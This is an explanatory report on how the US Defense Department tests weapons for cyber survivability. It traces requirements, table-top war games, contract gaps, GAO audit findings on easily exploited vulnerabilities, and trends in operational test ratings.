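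Reports must also cover two things that Gilmore's measures left out. The first is which of the defenders' detections matched real attack steps and which were false alarms. Without this distinction, defenders in the invented artillery test who raised an alarm every ten minutes would have appeared to detect nearly everything. The second is any harm that the defenders' own actions did to operations, since disconnecting a fire-control computer can delay the guns as much as hacking it.

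The manual is more permissive about white cards. It defines them as a tool for cases where live testing is "expensive and impractical", although cost was not among Gilmore's reasons. But it requires testers to report every card and its effect on the results, so a reader with the full report can still separate what the red team achieved from what the testers assumed.

The manual also covers planning for change after fielding. Programs must update a *mission-based risk assessment* at every acquisition decision and throughout the system's life. This assessment identifies the parts of a system that matter most to its mission and the ways an attacker might reach them. The list of things to examine has grown to include cloud services, suppliers and AI applications.

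The detailed instructions for cyber tests followed in February 2025, in the *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook*. According to OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), the guidebook builds on the canceled 2018 memo and contains checklists for test plans and for the data each phase should produce. The department meant it as interim guidance until it could publish joint instructions for developmental and operational testing. It has since issued a separate manual for developmental testing, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026).

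The guidebook calls for evaluating whether a system can *adapt* to cyber attacks, as well as prevent, mitigate and recover from them. The testers call these four abilities together *cyber survivability*. Adapting means keeping up with new threats and vulnerabilities, for example through a development process that can deliver software fixes quickly.

OPTEVFOR does not expect this addition to change how it carries out tests. That seems realistic, because a red team that leaves after the trial cannot watch a program respond to new attacks over several years. The 2024 manual calls for testers to provide evidence of adaptation where it applies, including actions a program only anticipates. But a plan to issue patches promptly is weaker evidence than a record of having issued them promptly, and the test may again have to rely on paperwork for this fourth ability.

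### How the Navy turns the rule into a plan

OPTEVFOR requires a cyber test for every Navy acquisition program that handles digital data. Planning should start at least nine months before the test, and for a warship or a global communications system it may take more than a year. The biggest cause of delay is getting the documents planners need, which include network diagrams, software versions, firewall settings, patching procedures and earlier test results. Sometimes the vendor owns the technical details and the contract does not require it to share them. If the documents never arrive, the test plan may have to record a limitation.

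Planning passes through four checkpoints, numbered 0 to 3. Checkpoint 0 is an administrative review of the schedule, budget, risks and missing documents. Most of the thinking happens at Checkpoint 1, where the officer in charge of the operational test has to explain the mission to the cyber test planner, who may be an expert on networks but know nothing about, say, hunting submarines. The planner then identifies the critical components by asking engineers what would happen if each one slowed down, stopped or received false information.

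Next, the planner works out how an attacker might reach those components. The places where an attacker could first get in form the *attack surface*, and a path from there to a critical component is an *attack vector*. On the invented artillery network, a maintenance laptop could be part of the attack surface, and the vector might run from the laptop through a server to the computer that sends the fire orders. OPTEVFOR also wants planners to check for less obvious routes, such as through an update device that someone connects to the internet.

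The planner uses this analysis to write the test objectives, with advice from the red team. The objectives follow the steps of a realistic attack, in which the attacker gets in, stays in, moves through the system and causes an effect. For the artillery network, an objective might be to start from the laptop and delay fire orders. OPTEVFOR does not want the team's favorite methods to determine the objectives, but once the test begins, the team decides how to achieve them.

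The planner also agrees on which components the team must not target. The team may not scan, touch or alter an *off-limits* component. The program office, the owner of the ship or aircraft, or a senior technical authority can declare a component off-limits, with written reasons such as danger to life, disruption of real operations or irreparable damage. A shortage of spare parts is not a sufficient reason. The program office must also propose another way to evaluate the component. The team may pass through a *no-strike* component to reach something else, but may not target it.

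These rules protect people and equipment, but they also give a program office some control over how its own product is tested. Only the authority that declared a component off-limits can lift the restriction, and the handbook allows reasons beyond those it lists. The main safeguard is that the test plan must list every off-limits item and the reason for restricting it, so the operational test office can see what the red team will not attack before approving the plan.

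About six months before the test, the planners settle the objectives, limitations and off-limits items at Checkpoint 2. For programs under oversight, they must brief the operational test office at least 180 days ahead. At Checkpoint 3, about four months before the test, the plan should be ready to sign, with cards for the test events and a final list of the data to collect. OPTEVFOR expects to deliver the plan to the operational test office 60 days ahead, although the 2024 manual allows as few as 30. The program must send the money at least 45 days ahead or risk cancellation, because most of the red team's members are contractors.

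The handbook also says when testers may skip a repeat cyber test. They ask whether the program has tried to correct the faults, whether any change has opened a new attack path, and whether new threats have appeared. If the answer to all three is no, they may decide not to retest, and an earlier verdict of "not cyber survivable" remains in force. A program can ask OPTEVFOR to confirm individual repairs, but that confirmation does not reverse the verdict. Reliability tests have no close equivalent to the question about new threats. A system that nobody has altered may still need another cyber test because its enemies have learned new ways to attack it.

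## Cyber requirements and earlier testing, from 2015

Programs usually reached the two-phase test of 2014 after their engineers had settled the design. Some faults are still easy to fix at that stage, such as a default password, which an administrator can change in minutes. But if an intruder can get from a vehicle's maintenance port to the computer that aims its gun, the program may have to separate the two with new hardware, repeat tests that the vehicle has already passed and refit every vehicle it has built. In 2018 GAO found that programs were discovering even basic cyber problems late in development because they had done little testing earlier.

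Often nobody had specified how well the system should resist a cyberattack. An operational tester could still measure how many fire missions an attack delayed, but the contractor could reply that it had built what the government ordered, and the government might have to pay more and wait longer for something better. According to GAO's summary of a 2015 report by RAND, a research organization, complete security is unattainable, so officials must decide in advance how much is enough for each system and mission.

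From 2015, the Defense Department tried to get programs to make that decision earlier and to start attacking their own systems while they could still change them.

### Cyber attack enters the survivability requirement

Before a military service buys a weapon, it writes down what the weapon must do. Officials call the measures most critical to the mission *key performance parameters*, and certain programs must include system survivability among them. In February 2015 the department revised its requirements manual so that survivability included the ability to prevent, mitigate and recover from cyber attacks.

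Programs develop such a requirement through several documents. An early one describes the need in general terms. The next, the capability development document, must contain cyber requirements that testers can measure, and officials must validate it before the program asks companies for proposals. Engineers then break the requirements into detailed specifications for the contract.

A speed requirement is straightforward to test. In GAO's example, a vehicle required to reach 60 miles per hour fails if it reaches only 55. But resistance to cyber attack depends on who attacks, so nobody can test a requirement that a system simply "withstand cyber attack". Whoever writes the requirement also has to specify an attacker and what the system should still be able to do during the attack.

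In January 2017 the Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published a guide to earning a *Cyber Survivability Endorsement*, its confirmation that a requirements document deals adequately with cyber attack. Work on a new system's requirements often starts before intelligence agencies have assessed the threat to the system, so the guide provides sample requirements that writers can adapt. It also gives a method for deciding how strong the protection should be.

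The writers first work out the system's *cyber survivability risk category* from the type of mission, how capable the expected adversary is, how much the system depends on computers and networks, and how much harm a compromise would do. A network that warns of missile launches would normally rank far above a depot's inventory system. The expected adversary serves as a rough reference attacker, perhaps years before a red team has a validated threat to portray.

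Ten *cyber survivability attributes* come next. Most concern prevention, such as controlling access and reducing the number of ways into the system. Others cover detecting anomalies, continuing in a degraded state, recovering, and keeping the system's configuration up to date. A later edition of the *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* matches the attributes to the parts of the survivability requirement that they support. Each attribute becomes more demanding as the risk category rises.

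Suppose the artillery network in the earlier invented example falls into a high category. For the recovery attribute, the writers might require that a crew restore fire orders within ten minutes of an attack by a state-backed team. Engineers could then choose controls to meet that target, such as a spare server, protected backups and a practiced procedure. In a lower category, the writers might allow an hour and assume a less capable attacker. In either case, testers could measure the recovery time against the limit.

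So the category determines the controls only indirectly, through the attributes, and engineers have to work out which controls support each attribute. Bodeau, Graubart and Laderman (2019), of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, wrote *Relationships Between Cyber Resiliency Constructs and Cyber Survivability Attributes* to help programs identify suitable controls, requirements and metrics. In *Cyber Resiliency Framework and Cyber Survivability Attributes*, Laderman, Bodeau and colleagues made an initial map of which controls support which attributes.

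The certification process uses separate categories, which lead to controls more directly. Since 2014, staff have rated the impact of losing a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. According to GAO, this rating and other factors determine a starting list of roughly 300 to 500 controls for a weapon in development, and the program then adjusts the list.

The Joint Staff was still arguing for survivability requirements years later. *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023), a briefing on the guide's third version, included a section on the hidden costs and risks of having no system-specific cyber requirements.

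### The six-phase guidebook

In July 2015 the department also published a *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook*, which described six phases of testing. The first four were part of developmental testing, and the last two were the operational phases that Gilmore had introduced the year before.

| Phase | Kind of test | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the cybersecurity requirements | Developmental | Collect the requirements, check that they are testable and start planning |
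| 2. Characterize the attack surface | Developmental | Identify the ways in and the functions an attacker might target |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Developmental | Look for weaknesses in components and the whole system with the developer's help, and fix them |
| 4. Adversarial cybersecurity developmental test | Developmental | Attack the system in a realistic setting, often a laboratory or cyber range |
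| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Operational | Search openly for vulnerabilities in operational conditions |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | Operational | Attack while a unit carries out its mission |

In the first two phases, the testers mostly read and analyze. They can start before there is a system to test, and they repeat the work as the design changes. In the third and fourth phases, they probe or attack components, prototypes or complete systems, ideally before the program decides to start production. By the fifth phase, the program should already have found and fixed the easy faults, so the scarce red teams can look for harder ones.

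The guidebook was advice, so programs had some freedom in how closely they followed it. The current edition replaces the six phases with five recurring activities (planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting). The work of the first two phases is still part of planning. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, now lists six planning tasks for testers: examining the requirements, the threat, the attack surface, the critical functions and earlier test results, and assessing the cyber risks to the mission.

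### The cyber table top

One way to assess those risks is a *cyber table top*, a war game in which people talk through attacks on a system during a mission without touching the system itself. The department issued its first guide to these games in 2018. The latest version, the Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), describes them as cheaper than other ways of assessing cyber risk to a mission. A program can run one before its design is finished, using assumptions or a stand-in design for the missing parts.

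The participants form three teams, although one person can serve on more than one. The control team plans the game, runs it and analyzes the results. The operational team consists of the people who will use, defend and maintain the system, along with some of its engineers. The opposing team plans the attacks. For this team, the guide recommends four to eight people with experience in offensive and defensive cyber work. It describes the team's leader as the most important person in the game and recommends choosing someone who has played before.

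Preparation usually takes 30 to 60 days. The control team gathers an analysis of which functions matter most, a map of the attack surface, a threat assessment and technical documents such as network diagrams and maintenance procedures. If intelligence about the threat is too limited, the opposing team may assume a highly capable attacker with a state's resources, basic knowledge of the system and access to its suppliers. The guide focuses more on what an adversary could attack than on what analysts think a particular adversary is targeting now.

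The game itself takes three to five days. The operational team writes a timeline of its mission while the opposing team prepares attacks, which must be plausible given the documents but don't have to be shown to work. The opposing team then presents its attacks one at a time, and the operators and engineers discuss what they would notice, what would happen to the mission and how they could work around the damage. The opposing team often changes an attack in response, or invents a new one. The guide calls for separate discussions of how attackers get in, move through the system and cause the effect, so that engineers can look for a fix at each stage.

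Every attack gets a score for mission impact and a score for likelihood, usually from 1 to 5. The control team drafts the impact scale in advance, and the operational team refines it. The guide's sample scale runs from 1 for a delay of less than five minutes to 5 for a delay of more than two and a half hours. The likelihood score can combine the effort an attack would take with its chance of success. The analysts then look up the two scores in a five-by-five matrix, based on a federal standard, to find the level of risk.

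In the guide's running example, a unit's two working drones take turns watching a terrorist training camp for 24 hours. The opposing team wants to stop the unit from filming a visiting leader. Suppose an insider uses a USB stick to infect a maintenance computer, which makes one drone report a false engine fault. (This attack and its likelihood scores are invented, but the times come from the guide.) A drone with a maintenance failure is out of action for 18 hours. The other can watch the camp for six hours, but then it needs half an hour to fly home, up to five hours of maintenance and half an hour to return. That could leave the camp unwatched for six hours, so the impact score is 5.

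If the group scores the likelihood at 3, the matrix gives a high risk. A maintainer might then point out that crews always confirm engine faults with a separate gauge, which would expose the false fault. If the group lowers the likelihood to 2, the risk falls to moderate. The engineers may still block unknown USB devices, and the testers now have a specific attack to try on the real equipment.

After the game, the analysts hold a series of meetings to finish the scores and record the existing and proposed defenses. They produce a risk matrix, prioritized recommendations, a technical briefing and a shorter one for executives. The scores are only rankings, so a likelihood of 4 doesn't mean an attack is twice as likely as one scored 2, and another group could score both differently. The guide acknowledges that a table top covers only a sample of plausible attacks, and leaves checking the findings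 and filling the gaps to later tests.

### What was missing from the contracts

A requirement or recommendation changes a weapon only if someone tells the company that builds it. The department warned programs in its guidance that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it."

In March 2021, GAO reported on whether programs had followed this advice. It examined five major programs from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps: a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. GAO also selected Air Force programs but had to drop them, mainly because the pandemic restricted its access to classified information.

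GAO could fully assess only three of the five contracts, and none of the three had cyber requirements when the government signed them. Of the other two, one had its requirements in a classified document, and the other was an initial contract that covered only part of the design. GAO chose the programs for variety and practicality, so these results do not show how often contracts across the department lacked cyber requirements.

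The government later added cyber requirements to three of the contracts. One set was detailed but mostly specified controls the system had to have. The other two only required the contractor, in general terms, to follow the department's cyber policies. Contractors told GAO that the government often asked for a system that would "be cyber resilient", which gave them too little information to design one.

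None of the contracts had clear cyber criteria at the outset for accepting or rejecting a system, and GAO found none that explained how the government would verify cyber requirements. Some of the contracts were very precise about other requirements. One specified how much vibration the system had to withstand in transport, with separate limits for jet and propeller aircraft. Another described the terrain and speeds for a fuel efficiency test.

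Carelessness is probably only part of the explanation. Staff at one program tried to write cyber requirements in terms of performance but could not agree on them with the contractor. A list of controls is easier to agree on because both sides can see whether each control is there. A performance requirement makes the contractor responsible for the outcome of an attack, even though the contractor can't control the attacker's skill.

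All five programs signed their initial contracts in 2015 or 2016, when the survivability requirement was new and the Joint Staff had not yet published its guide. The services issued their detailed instructions for the new certification process even later. So the sample shows how slowly the policy reached contracts, but not whether later contracts were better.

GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps tell their programs how to put cyber requirements, acceptance criteria and verification into contracts. The Air Force had already done this in a 2019 guidebook with sample contract language. The Navy's aviation command also had templates, but it promoted them only among its own programs. These templates required the government and the contractor to meet soon after signing and agree on the controls.

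The Army published its guidance in March 2022, and GAO closed that recommendation. The Navy revised its acquisition instruction the next month but left out contracting. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish a new instruction for both the Navy and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after GAO's report.

### What the 2026 manual requires

The Defense Department's general test instruction of November 2020, reproduced in the Department of the Air Force's *Test and Evaluation* (2021), made it policy to conduct cyber testing during development. The detailed procedures remained in guidebooks, and a manual to make them binding was still unsigned in July 2025, according to the Department of Defense (2025). The manual took effect on February 25, 2026, as Department of War (DoW) Manual 5000.103.

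The manual covers all the department's systems, including research prototypes that may later join military networks. It also covers fielded systems when something relevant changes, such as the software, the mission or the methods of likely attackers. Each program must set up a cyber working group at the start or before its first request for proposals. The group's mission-based risk assessments must each include a war game with attackers, defenders, operators and design engineers. A cyber table top meets this requirement.

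The manual now requires developmental cyber testing before every certification decision, and programs cannot use the certification process as a substitute for the test. Officials who grant an authority to operate must receive the current test results, so they can no longer rely only on evidence that the controls are in place.

Test planners may not leave out a component because they know it has weaknesses or expect it to fail. The test team may not change the plan for those reasons either, and must run every planned test. Without these rules, a program could get a reassuring report by postponing tests of its worst subsystem. The testers must be independent of the developers and must finish checking the fixes before the final review of whether the system is ready for its operational test.

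The manual also requires program managers to pay for a realistic test environment, such as a laboratory or a digital copy of the system, and maintain it throughout the system's life. Where necessary, they must also budget for equipment that testers can damage or restore. Such equipment could let testers carry out some destructive attacks that would be too dangerous on a ship at sea.

Program managers must also make sure that contracts require contractors to test for cyber weaknesses throughout development, including on prototypes, and to let the government observe. Contractors must also provide design information and test data, give the government access to their facilities and laboratories, and, where applicable, supply source code or the right to reverse engineer the software. These terms should spare test planners some of the trouble the Navy had getting documents from vendors.

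Before a product enters the government's own developmental tests, it must go through an acceptance test. The test team recommends whether to accept the product or send it back for repair. If the government rejects it because of vulnerabilities that an attacker could reach and exploit, the contract should make the contractor responsible for dealing with them. The contractor must supply test evidence that the fix works.

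These rules still leave programs considerable discretion. The test team only makes recommendations, and the program manager decides what to do about a vulnerable product. Some activities are optional or depend on the program, and the Under Secretary for research and engineering can approve exceptions for certain major programs. The manual also doesn't specify how strong an attack each system must withstand. Under the manual, the working group checks that the requirements are measurable and suggests changes if they aren't, so a program with weak requirements could follow all the procedures and still build a vulnerable system.

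### Which steps changed designs

The best evidence of a changed design comes from testing. All five programs in GAO's 2021 sample had done cyber assessments during acquisition or planned to. One had completed two cooperative and two adversarial assessments within a year, and its officials said they had changed the design because of the results. This is a single report from a program's own staff, but it describes what early testing should achieve.

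In GAO's 2020 review of major programs, 14 of 42 still had not completed any cyber assessment. GAO had earlier found that even some programs that did test left known vulnerabilities unfixed from one round of testing to the next.

The certification categories seem to have had less influence. Three of the five programs GAO reviewed began to use the new certification process only after their services issued instructions, and some applied it retroactively. Staff at one program chose all their security controls before they determined the system's risk category, which was supposed to guide that choice, so determining the category mainly completed the paperwork.

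The survivability requirement is harder to judge. It obliged requirements writers to consider cyber attack, and it gave testers something to cite when a program claimed that nobody had asked for protection. But the contracts GAO reviewed show that a requirement could exist in policy without reaching the engineers who designed the weapon. There is no comparable count of contracts signed after the Joint Staff's guide came out.

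Table tops are more likely to change a design, because they bring engineers and attackers together while changes are still cheap. The Department of War guide lists many benefits, including better design decisions early in development, but gives no figures for how many recommendations programs adopted. Table tops most reliably produce briefings and a set of attacks to test. The design changes only if the program manager pays for the recommended fixes.

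The acceptance test in the 2026 manual may be more effective than any of these steps, because it happens while the government can still refuse delivery. It is too new to have a track record. Its effectiveness will also depend on the contract, since a company that never agreed to fix cyber weaknesses can ask for more money to do so.

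## What the cyber tests found and how programs responded

In October 2018, GAO published its first report devoted to the cybersecurity of new weapons. The auditors read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons and interviewed staff at nine major programs and officials from the National Security Agency and all the military test organizations. They found that nearly every major program that went through operational testing in those years had cyber vulnerabilities that could stop it from carrying out its mission.

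GAO named no weapons and left out identifying details to keep the report unclassified. Readers cannot tell whether two of its examples concern the same weapon, or how many tests went as badly as the worst ones. GAO also chose the nine programs for its interviews to cover every service and include weapons with many connections to others, so the interviews do not represent the department as a whole.

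Some programs may have fixed their faults between testing and fielding. Because weapons take so long to develop, GAO expected the results to reflect mostly the policies that predated the changes begun in 2014. The report describes the condition of weapons when the new rules took effect, but it doesn't show whether the rules helped.

### Easy ways in

In one test, a two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A team in a different test displayed a message on users' screens to insert two quarters to continue. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

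The test teams used basic to moderate techniques, and several relied on free software or information from the internet. Programs had installed commercial or open-source software on several weapons without changing the default password, so the testers looked up the password online and gained administrator access to that software.

One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, so the password would not have stopped an amateur. But a test official warned GAO against using such times to measure security, because an attacker with months to work does not care whether a password takes hours or days to break.

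Parts of some systems shut down just from being scanned, which is one of the first things most attackers would do. In one case the testers had to stop for safety reasons.

The test reports also show that a security control can be present and still fail. One system used a standard safeguard, limiting what each user could do according to their role. But it did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password as they crossed the network.

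Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers but not insiders, who have accounts on the system, or "near-siders", who have no account but can physically reach it. GAO's example is a visitor touring a Navy ship.

### Warnings that did not help

The defenders often did not know they were under attack. One test team worked for several weeks without detection. Another was deliberately "noisy", making no effort to hide, and the defenders still did not detect it.

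In several cases the equipment worked. Intrusion detection systems correctly identified the testers' activity as suspicious, but the users never learned of the warnings. System logs also recorded this activity, but the operators did not read them, and one system had no written procedure for doing so.

The detector on one system always showed red, and its operators had stopped paying attention to it. An alarm is useful only if it sounds more often during an attack than at other times, so the operators could not use this one to recognize an attack. Buying a more sensitive detector could make this problem worse.

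Another team imitated a denial-of-service attack by rebooting a system, which briefly stopped it from carrying out its mission. The operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed for no apparent reason. Testers would normally count unexplained crashes against a weapon's suitability, but here the poor reliability also made an attack harder to notice.

When operators did not notice an attack, the testers told them about it to see how they would respond. Some still could not respond effectively. In one test, the operators spotted the intrusion attempts themselves and tried to block the test team, but the team easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

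The problems extended beyond the cases GAO had selected. The operational test office's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2016 reported that most operational tests had found significant vulnerabilities, as well as limits on systems' ability to continue a mission or recover quickly after an attacker got in.

### The dispute over realism

Many program officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber test. Officials at one defense agency had no test results to support their confidence and instead listed the controls they had installed.

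Others had test results but did not believe them. Officials from one program objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from another said the testers had asked for details of the system's design, and they considered an attack unrealistic if it relied on the program office to identify the weak spots.

The test organizations and the National Security Agency rejected these objections. Testers get extra information and access because, unlike real attackers, they must work within a test's schedule and budget. The extra help lets them imitate a moderate or advanced attacker in the time they have.

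This substitution is reasonable, but it changes what the test measures. If testers start with an ordinary user's password and become administrators within a day, they have shown that the step from user to administrator is easy, but not how long an outsider would need to steal the first password. That might take one deceptive email or years of failed attempts. GAO's report gives no estimate of how much time a given level of access saves an attacker, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one that applied to every system.

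So the program officials had a point about the overall chance of a successful attack from outside, but that was a weak reason to dismiss the findings. Anyone can look up a default password online. The help testers received also doesn't explain why operators ignored an alarm, failed to read their logs or missed a team that was not hiding. A program could usefully ask which of the testers' steps depended on that help, and the 2014 procedure already required testers to record where each attack step began.

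A Pentagon magazine had published a broader complaint two years before GAO's report. In *Improving Acquisition From Within*, Frank Kendall (2016), then the under secretary in charge of acquisition, published lightly edited comments from the department's program executive officers, each of whom supervises a group of programs. One unnamed officer wrote that a "Survivable" rating in an official operational test was "nearly impossible" to achieve. Kendall presented the officers' remarks "without comment", so this was not necessarily his own view.

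The officer thought the criteria were poorly defined. A program could meet its requirements and still fail, because the service test agency or the operational test office decided independently what counted as success. The simulated enemy was often too strong, as when a nation state attacked a brigade-sized unit. The officer also thought tests exaggerated the danger from insiders and understated the protection from layered defenses.

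The objection about criteria seems fair, because a program manager could not easily know in advance how much protection would be enough. Gilmore's 2014 memo set no pass mark, and the survivability requirement had included cyber attack for only about a year when Kendall collected the comments.

The objection about the enemy is less convincing. The attackers portrayed in the reports GAO read tended to have low to moderate ability. Even if some tests did use a state-level attacker, a brigade that fights a major power will face that power's hackers too.

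The officer wanted operational tests to have standard rules for cyber attacks and to let outside cyber protection teams help the defenders. The operational test office's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2015 offers some evidence for allowing that help. It reports that a local team hunting for intruders, supported by one of these outside teams, found the simulated enemy by reviewing logs. As in the earlier exercises, leaving out such help could make a unit look more vulnerable than it would be in the field.

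The officer also wanted test reports to judge the program rather than the whole network. This makes sense for assigning repairs, since the manager of a radio program cannot fix someone else's server, but not for judging a mission, because an attacker can reach the radio through that server.

In another comment that Kendall printed, an officer objected to independent testers having "virtually unlimited authority" to commit programs to expensive tests, and proposed letting a service's leaders adjust test plans. Those leaders could also have insisted on tests that others had overlooked. But the proposal would have given the services that buy weapons more control over how hard the tests were, and Congress had created the operational test office partly to protect tests from that kind of influence.

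### Old faults in new tests

GAO reported that testers exploited vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had already found. One weapon's earlier assessment had identified 20 vulnerabilities. Testers returned to find only one corrected, and they used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Program officials said that they had identified a solution but that for some reason it had not been put in place, and they blamed contractor error. In a test of another system, the team exploited 10 previously identified vulnerabilities.

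According to NDIA's *CSE Support to Future and Legacy DoD Systems* (2021), a briefing for the defense industry's association, the operational test office reported finding the same "dirty dozen" vulnerabilities every year in almost every system. It told the deputy secretary of defense this before he called for a cyber requirement in 2015. Several weapons had also reached operational testing with serious faults that their programs knew about and should already have fixed.

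Timing explains part of this. SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2025), a briefing from a research center that works for the department, says the government often does cyber testing only during operational tests, with no money or time set aside for repairs. A manager who learns of a serious fault at that stage has to delay the weapon, find money elsewhere or accept the risk.

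Secrecy is another reason. According to GAO, the department typically classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher. Some experts told the auditors that designers could repeat an old system's flaw in a new one because nobody had told them about it. Staff at one heavily connected program said that their system was only as secure as the least secure system it connected to, but that they could not find out about vulnerabilities in those systems.

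The department has good reason to restrict this information, since a list of flaws in American weapons would be very useful to an enemy. But secrecy can explain only some of the repeated faults, because the danger of others, such as default passwords, is well known outside classified circles.

The department's inspector general has tried to find out more systematically what happens to faults after a test. In March 2020 it published an audit, following up on a similar report from 2012, of how commands and other defense organizations dealt with vulnerabilities that red teams had found. Nextgov's *DOD’s Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon’s Watchdog Says* (2020) reported that the Joint Staff agreed to revise its rules to require organizations to address such vulnerabilities and report what they had done.

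The DoD Office of Inspector General (2020) lists four of the audit's recommendations as open. One asks Southern Command, which runs US military operations in most of Latin America, to take basic steps to manage its unrepaired vulnerabilities. It was to rank them by risk, deal with the most serious immediately, and adopt a plan with milestones for any it could not fix at once.

That audit dealt largely with red team findings at commands. In January 2020 the inspector general had also announced an audit of weapons and other systems in development, to determine how far the department had accepted, reduced or removed the vulnerabilities found in their cyber tests. GAO's report lacked this information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Termination of the Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) shows that the office canceled the audit that October because of the pandemic.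 Without that audit's results, GAO's figure of 1 in 20 remains an example from one program and may be far from typical.

### The evaluations that Congress ordered

Congress had already acted on weapons in service or close to it. Section 1647 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016 required the department to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of its major weapons by the end of 2019. Defense One's *Congress Orders $200M Antivirus Scan for the Pentagon's Major Weapons* (2015) reported that the effort would cost $200 million and that lawmakers would receive quarterly progress updates. The article connected the order to the operational test office's annual report of January 2015, which had described significant vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons programs.

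According to GAO, the law also required the department to develop strategies for reducing the risks it found, so the task was larger than the "antivirus scan" in the headline. The department's acquisition office led the work with the military test organizations. They compiled what was already known about each weapon and ran some new tests, mostly on fielded systems. Some of those systems had entered service without any cyber test, and the department had no permanent process for rechecking them as their software aged.

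For two types of mission, the acquisition office also tried to include cyber attacks in large exercises. It wanted to learn how a weakness in one weapon could affect the others, and what commanders could use instead if they lost a system. Ordinary weapons tests seldom showed this because they focused on one system at a time.

The officials who ran the evaluations were not allowed to tell other programs about the specific vulnerabilities they found. They could share general lessons, which might improve future designs, but a program that used the same faulty component as another might still have to find the fault itself.

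The department also risked counting an assignment as finished too soon. Its 2015 cyber strategy had included a similar task of assessing weapons, and its principal cyber adviser had closed that task by 2017. GAO recommended changing the criteria for closing tasks to reflect whether anyone had carried out the tasks.

The Army set up a program called the Cyberspace Operational-Resilience Assessment – Platform to meet the requirements of section 1647, according to HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a summary of one Army budget line. The program, which now operates under a law from fiscal 2024, began by conducting new assessments and has since turned to coordinating repairs based on what existing assessments have found.

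Spending on the budget line was $88.3 million in fiscal 2019, the year of the original deadline, and $4.5 million the year after. It stayed between about $5 million and $7 million through fiscal 2024. Congress provided $10.1 million for fiscal 2025, and the Army asked for $6.4 million for fiscal 2026. The drop suggests that no central repair fund of similar size followed the large burst of evaluation. It does not prove that the Army stopped making repairs, because individual weapons programs probably paid for many of them from their own budgets.

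The Army now looks for repairs that would help several weapons at once, and for gaps between weapons that have to work together. It also wants to automate how it collects vulnerability data and to send software updates to deployed weapons electronically. These priorities are sensible for an organization with a backlog of known faults. But the fiscal 2026 request eliminated the budget line's funding for a red team. The Army said the cut was part of its shift from finding faults to fixing them, although a red team is also one of the better ways to check whether a fix works.

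Congress ordered comparable evaluations of military installations in the following year's defense act. The Army had a plan for dealing with the vulnerabilities those evaluations identified, but when the DoD Office of Inspector General began to audit the response, it found that the Department of the Navy had none. It then narrowed the audit to that department. Although this case concerns bases rather than weapons, it shows that ordering an evaluation does not by itself get vulnerabilities fixed.

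Weapons can need repairs for decades. The DoD Office of Inspector General audited how programs manage cyber risk during the operations and support phase, which follows delivery. One of the weapons in the audit, the B-2 bomber, had been in that phase for 16 years. The inspector general made no recommendations but urged other programs to consider the good practices described in the audit. In its briefing, SERC warns that systems become less survivable over time while attackers improve, and it calls for testing systems in service, including hunting for intruders who may already be inside.

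### How often systems earn a "survivable" rating

The operational test office's ratings provide a longer record than GAO's case studies. The office's annual report for fiscal 2025 compares that year's ratings with those from the previous nine years.

| Verdict | Fiscal 2016–2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
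| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Over the nine years, systems were less likely to be rated survivable than effective or suitable. But nearly a third were rated survivable, so the program executive officer exaggerated in calling this "nearly impossible", at least for the years that followed.

Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend from the rise in the survivable share from 30 to 50 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for 6 out of 12 runs from about 21 to 79 percent. In about one in seven random draws of 12 systems from the 144 in the table, at least half would be survivable. The other two verdicts moved in the opposite direction that year, but they are also based on small groups.

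The mix of systems also changes from year to year. One year's group might include several ships and business networks, and the next year's might be mostly missiles and trucks, which give a hacker fewer ways in. The office reviews only programs on its oversight list, which shrank in fiscal 2025. That year it published evaluations of 28 systems, 16 of them without a survivability verdict. In some cases the testers had too little data for a full evaluation, and in others the office had covered the subject before or considered it outside the scope of the report. If systems without a verdict tend to be better or worse than the rest, the percentage will be misleading.

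The "survivable" rating covers more than cybersecurity, so an armored vehicle could fail because of its armor. Still, cyber attack seems to account for many of the failures. In fiscal 2025 the office rated four systems not survivable and two partially survivable, primarily because of cyber vulnerabilities. In an earlier annual report, the office said cyber threats and vulnerabilities were repeatedly a major reason for rating a system not survivable.

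Finally, the test can change, as it did when the office began asking for an advanced cyber threat in every test plan. If testers attack harder each year, the share of survivable systems could stay the same while the systems improve. If testers get less time or more components are off-limits, the share could rise without any improvement. In fiscal 2025 the office considered testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. The limitations it reported included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers.

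### Signs of improvement

The clearest evidence that defenses can work comes from military networks rather than weapons. In its report on fiscal 2015, the operational test office said that layered defenses against common attacks, such as deceptive emails, had forced the simulated enemy to take more time and use more advanced methods. Such a delay may give a unit time to finish its mission, even if the attackers eventually get in.

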